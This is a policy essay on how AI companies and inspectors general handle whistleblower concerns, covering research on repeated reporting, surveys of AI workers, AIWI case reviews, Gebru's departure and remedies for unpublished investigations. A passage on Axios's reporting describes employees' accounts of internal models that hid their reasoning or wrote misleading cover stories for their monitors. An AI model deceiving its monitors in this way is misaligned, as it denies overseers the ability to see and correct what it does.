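Inspectors general could tell the public more by publishing how many complaints concerned AI, how many they substantiated and how many led an agency to change a system. They could withhold programme names, and combine several years' figures if a small number might identify someone. Congress would still need to examine individual cases in private to check that the inspectors general had categorised them correctly.

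## What unresolved and unpublished investigations do to trust

An employee who raised a concern may not accept the result of the investigation, especially if the findings are secret. They can then report the concern again, take it outside the organization, or give up. Most research on this choice comes from public services and other ordinary workplaces, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how their staff respond.

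### What employees do after an answer they distrust

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, analysed 868 cases from a British advice line for people who want to report wrongdoing at work. Callers generally raised a concern two or three times inside their organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all, and tended to look for a more independent recipient each time.

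Board Agenda reported, in an article on the same cases, that 91% of whistleblowers first spoke up internally. Dedicated channels for raising concerns led to more investigations, but in at least half of these the whistleblower doubted the investigation was serious. These figures come from what callers told the advice line, and people who were satisfied with the first answer they got had little reason to call.

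Vandekerckhove and Phillips also reviewed several earlier studies that looked at more than one attempt to report.

| Study | Participants and design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and Miethe, 1999 | Interviews with more than 200 US whistleblowers | They considered outside authorities only after raising the concern internally twice |
| Donkin and colleagues, 2008 | Two surveys of Australian public sector workers | 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% stayed there |
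| Mansbach and Bachner, 2010 | Israeli nurses responding to invented scenarios | Willingness to report fell at each step of escalation |
| Skivenes and Trygstad, 2010 | Norwegian public sector workers | 36% reported again after getting no improvement or explanation |
| Lewis and Vandekerckhove, 2015 | Survey covering UK health service trusts | Staff who had followed the official procedure were more likely to go outside if it failed or led to retaliation |

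Rothschild and Miethe found that whistleblowers often became more determined when managers tried to discredit or punish them. This suggests that a bad response can create the persistence a company hoped to avoid. But people with serious concerns may be both harder to satisfy and more likely to persist, and none of these results separates the effect of the response from the effect of the concern's seriousness. A better test would compare similar concerns, some closed with a full explanation and others with only a notice that the case was closed.

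On a secret AI project, an employee whose safety concern is rejected may have nobody more independent to tell. If only a dozen people know about a model and most of them report to the same executive, an employee who raises the concern again may have to take it to the person who rejected it the first time.

Well-known whistleblowers are more likely than callers to an advice line to report first to someone outside their organization. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half made their first report outside, compared with about 9% of the British callers, and at least 83% made their last report outside. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, since someone who tells a manager twice and then gives up is unlikely to appear on a public list.

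Beri and Baker also recorded whether people had doubted that anyone would act on a report. They found this doubt in 12 cases, no sign of it in five, and unclear evidence in 13, so the true share was between 40% (12 of 30) and 83% (25 of 30). All 30 people reported anyway, so this range can't show how often distrust keeps people silent. IZA World of Labor lists the fear that nobody will act among the main reasons for silence, and warns that poor internal procedures can discourage reporting.

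### What a low substantiation rate means

Some government employees who suffer retaliation complain to an inspector general. A low share of substantiated complaints has several possible explanations, which makes it hard to judge the office by that figure alone.

Suppose an inspector general receives 1,000 retaliation complaints and substantiates 50. If only those 50 were true, the office caught every case. If 500 were true, it caught one in ten, and 450 of the 950 people it turned away, or about 47%, had suffered retaliation. The published rate would be 5% either way. An outside reviewer could tell the difference by reinvestigating a random sample of the closed cases.

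A competent investigator can also fail to substantiate a true complaint because the burden of proof is too high. Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for speaking up, so the result often depends on which side has to prove the motive. The UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* lists reversing the burden of proof as a possible reform. Another item on the list concerns an "apparent need to raise perfect concerns".

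Complaints can also fail simply because the law doesn't cover them. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* describes an "expectation gap" between what people think whistleblowing means and what the legal tests require. In many places, an AI researcher who suffers retaliation after reporting a dangerous but lawful model could have their complaint rejected because of this gap, and the rejection wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

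Staffing also matters. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received an award. These figures don't give a success rate, because awards often come years after the tip and only large penalties qualify. They also cite a claim that only 30 to 50 people sift the tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year. A team with that workload will probably miss some good tips.

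Even complainants who eventually win may wait a long time. Vandekerckhove's *Making whistleblowing work for society* describes research on employment tribunals in England and Wales from 2015 to 2018, which found that whistleblowers were waiting longer and longer for redress. Colleagues deciding whether to speak up will notice this delay well before they learn the outcome.

### Surveys of AI workers

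*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of AI workers by the firm Movchan Agency, in which 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. The 82% figure is the most striking one about AI workers, but also one of the weakest. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count.

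Those fears are plausible, given that OpenAI once used equity in its exit agreements. But "AI workers" can mean anyone from a researcher at Anthropic to someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, and the result depends heavily on whom the agency asked. Keeping quiet in a meeting is also different from giving up after a failed investigation.

AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI insiders, designed a more careful survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to AIWI, respondents could skip any question, including which company they worked for, and the survey included trivial questions that only real employees should be able to answer. This is a sensible way to reach frightened people without collecting their names, but people with a grievance are still more likely to fill in a survey about grievances.

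Smaller studies can suggest what to look for. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research suggesting that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The researchers plan to test this with a larger survey.

AIWI also quoted insiders in *Call on AI companies*, its 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If such consequences are common, counting dismissals will miss most of the harm. When AIWI launched the campaign, none of the major AI companies published data on how well their channels worked.

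### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case review

In March 2026 AIWI published six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 involving anonymous sources, chosen from more than 70 it had identified. The named cases are Frances Haugen at Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Shane Jones at Microsoft, and Daniel Kokotajlo together with the other signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter.

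AIWI reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company. It counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and any case famous enough to make the list has probably drawn scrutiny. A warning that a manager ignored and nobody else heard about could not be on the list. AIWI asked the whistleblowers for feedback but did not contact the companies, so the accounts may also leave out a company's best defence.

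The cases give limited support to the idea that people report externally when internal channels fail. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* states that people in the named cases used internal channels first. But AIWI's own case list shows only external reporting for Haugen and the *Right to Warn* group, so only four of the six cases fit that claim.

Personal outcomes for the six people vary widely. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published its review.

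The 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* come from press reports published between March 2025 and February 2026. Their sources range from one unnamed person to more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Some cases, such as a story about delays to OpenAI's data-centre project, are not safety warnings. Another is about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, whose leaders spoke under their own names.

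AIWI attributes six of the 16 to OpenAI and five to xAI, although its list appears to contain seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. Either count could reflect how closely journalists follow these companies as well as how many problems they have.

In one of the anonymous cases, according to AIWI's summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles and used it to identify employees who had access to the leaked information. An employee who knows about such a tool might not write a concern down, which would leave a later investigation with less evidence.

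### Google's inquiry into Timnit Gebru's departure

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. According to AIWI, she had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication, and about 7,000 people signed an open letter about her departure.

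In February 2021 Google told staff that it had completed an internal inquiry and announced changes, including new procedures for handling sensitive departures, but it did not publish the findings. The same day, it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. That accusation would be a matter for a leak investigation, which could not settle how executives had treated Gebru.

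The new procedures may have helped the next researcher in a dispute over a paper. They suggest that Google saw a weakness in the old procedures, though companies sometimes change rules mainly to end a controversy. Without the findings, the remaining staff couldn't tell whether the executives had broken the old rules or whether the new rules would have changed the outcome.

### Reports of fear and organising in autumn 2026

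In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that employees at Google DeepMind in London were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. A month earlier, according to KJZZ, the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI had warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The researchers are well placed to hear from those colleagues, but they have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm.

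Other employees have spoken out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes joint letters by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including a petition on pacing AI development with more than 1,000 supporters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

Both pictures could be accurate, because an internal channel may work for researchers who are hard to replace and still fail almost everyone else. Curi mentions pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An annotation worker at xAI who reports child abuse material has none of that bargaining power.

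Some activists want employees to organise across companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points to the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff and argues that US labour law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions, which could include whistleblower protections and the staffing of safety teams. The post is an advocate's reading of the law, and it concedes that workers can be fired for striking over an issue unrelated to the workplace. A staff organisation could press a company to explain the results of its inquiries, a demand that would be risky for one employee to make alone.

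On 24 November, Axios published the broadest of these accounts, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of these people described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees of AI companies said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks.

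Two dozen sources make it hard to dismiss the dispute as the complaint of a few malcontents. But the number doesn't show what share of the staff agree, because the two companies employ thousands of people, some sources work elsewhere, and reporters don't choose their sources at random. It also doesn't show that internal channels had failed. A source might talk to a journalist because managers ignored a report, or to influence a decision the company hasn't made yet.

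An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the most capable systems inside the companies. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would give customers and outside researchers fewer chances to find faults. Safety would then depend more on insiders and on whether anyone investigated their warnings properly.

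### The case for keeping findings private

One good reason for an organisation not to publish an investigation is fairness to the person accused. If a report refers to "a manager on the monitoring team" and the team has two managers, colleagues will soon work out who it is. An accusation that investigators couldn't substantiate may then damage that person's reputation for years.

Witnesses need protection too. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample received death threats, though well-known cases probably attract more threats. Employees will also say less to an investigator if they expect their words to appear online. Publishing a report can create a security risk if it explains how to defeat a safeguard that the company hasn't repaired.

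Legal privilege is the most difficult of these reasons. If a company publishes its lawyers' conclusions, others may argue that it has given up privilege over the interviews and notes behind them. Musk's lawyers made a similar argument about OpenAI's 2024 summary. If companies expected to lose privilege whenever they published such conclusions, some would ask their lawyers narrower questions or hold no inquiry.

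These reasons mostly justify withholding part of a report. A company can keep names, interview notes and instructions for an attack secret and still disclose which events the investigators examined, which records they could not open and what standard of proof they used. Protecting witnesses does not explain why OpenAI's summary omitted the standard of proof. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the related point that a clear reporting process can serve accountability while protecting trade secrets and security.

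### Testing the partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the scope of the investigation with a list of its limits. Readers could then tell whether a finding of "no evidence" came from a thorough inquiry or a narrow one. The list has to be complete, though. Microsoft's list in May 2025 did not mention that its customer's files on Azure were off limits.

A company could also let an outsider check its summary against the full report. METR and Redwood Research did something close to this when they commented on OpenAI's redactions to their Hugging Face report. A law firm could likewise check a client's summary of the firm's findings. Such a check would catch a misleading summary, but it would not show that the investigators had asked the right questions or found the right witnesses.

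For work that is too sensitive to publish, the full report could go to a reader with the necessary clearance, as the Trailblazer audit did. Unless that reader has the power to act and permission to say publicly whether the summary is fair, the arrangement will do little for trust among people who can't read the full report. In the United States, a company that gives a privileged report to a regulator risks losing the privilege against everyone else, so legislators might need to protect such disclosures.

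A right of reply can catch mistakes before the final report. The accused may have an innocent explanation, and the person who raised the concern may notice that investigators searched the wrong team's logs. Both could comment on the relevant parts of a draft under a duty of confidentiality. This takes time. An early copy could also help someone coordinate a story with other witnesses, so investigators would have to secure the main evidence first.

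Some US government agencies go further and allow an appeal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-run effort to build very capable AI, uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions as a model. Employees there can report a potential safety failure and appeal if they think the review panel's decision didn't address it. According to the proposal, fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. But OpenAI's 2026 policy offers no appeal, so even an imperfect appeal process would be an improvement.

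Setting a date to reopen the case would help most when the concern is about the future. Suppose an engineer warns that a new design will make models impossible to monitor, and tests on the current model are ambiguous. The company could write down what result would change its mind and repeat the tests before it trains the next model. It should reopen the technical question without automatically reopening accusations against individuals, who are entitled to a final answer. A manager could still treat the second review as a formality, but this is less likely if the engineer, or someone the engineer trusts, can see the new results.
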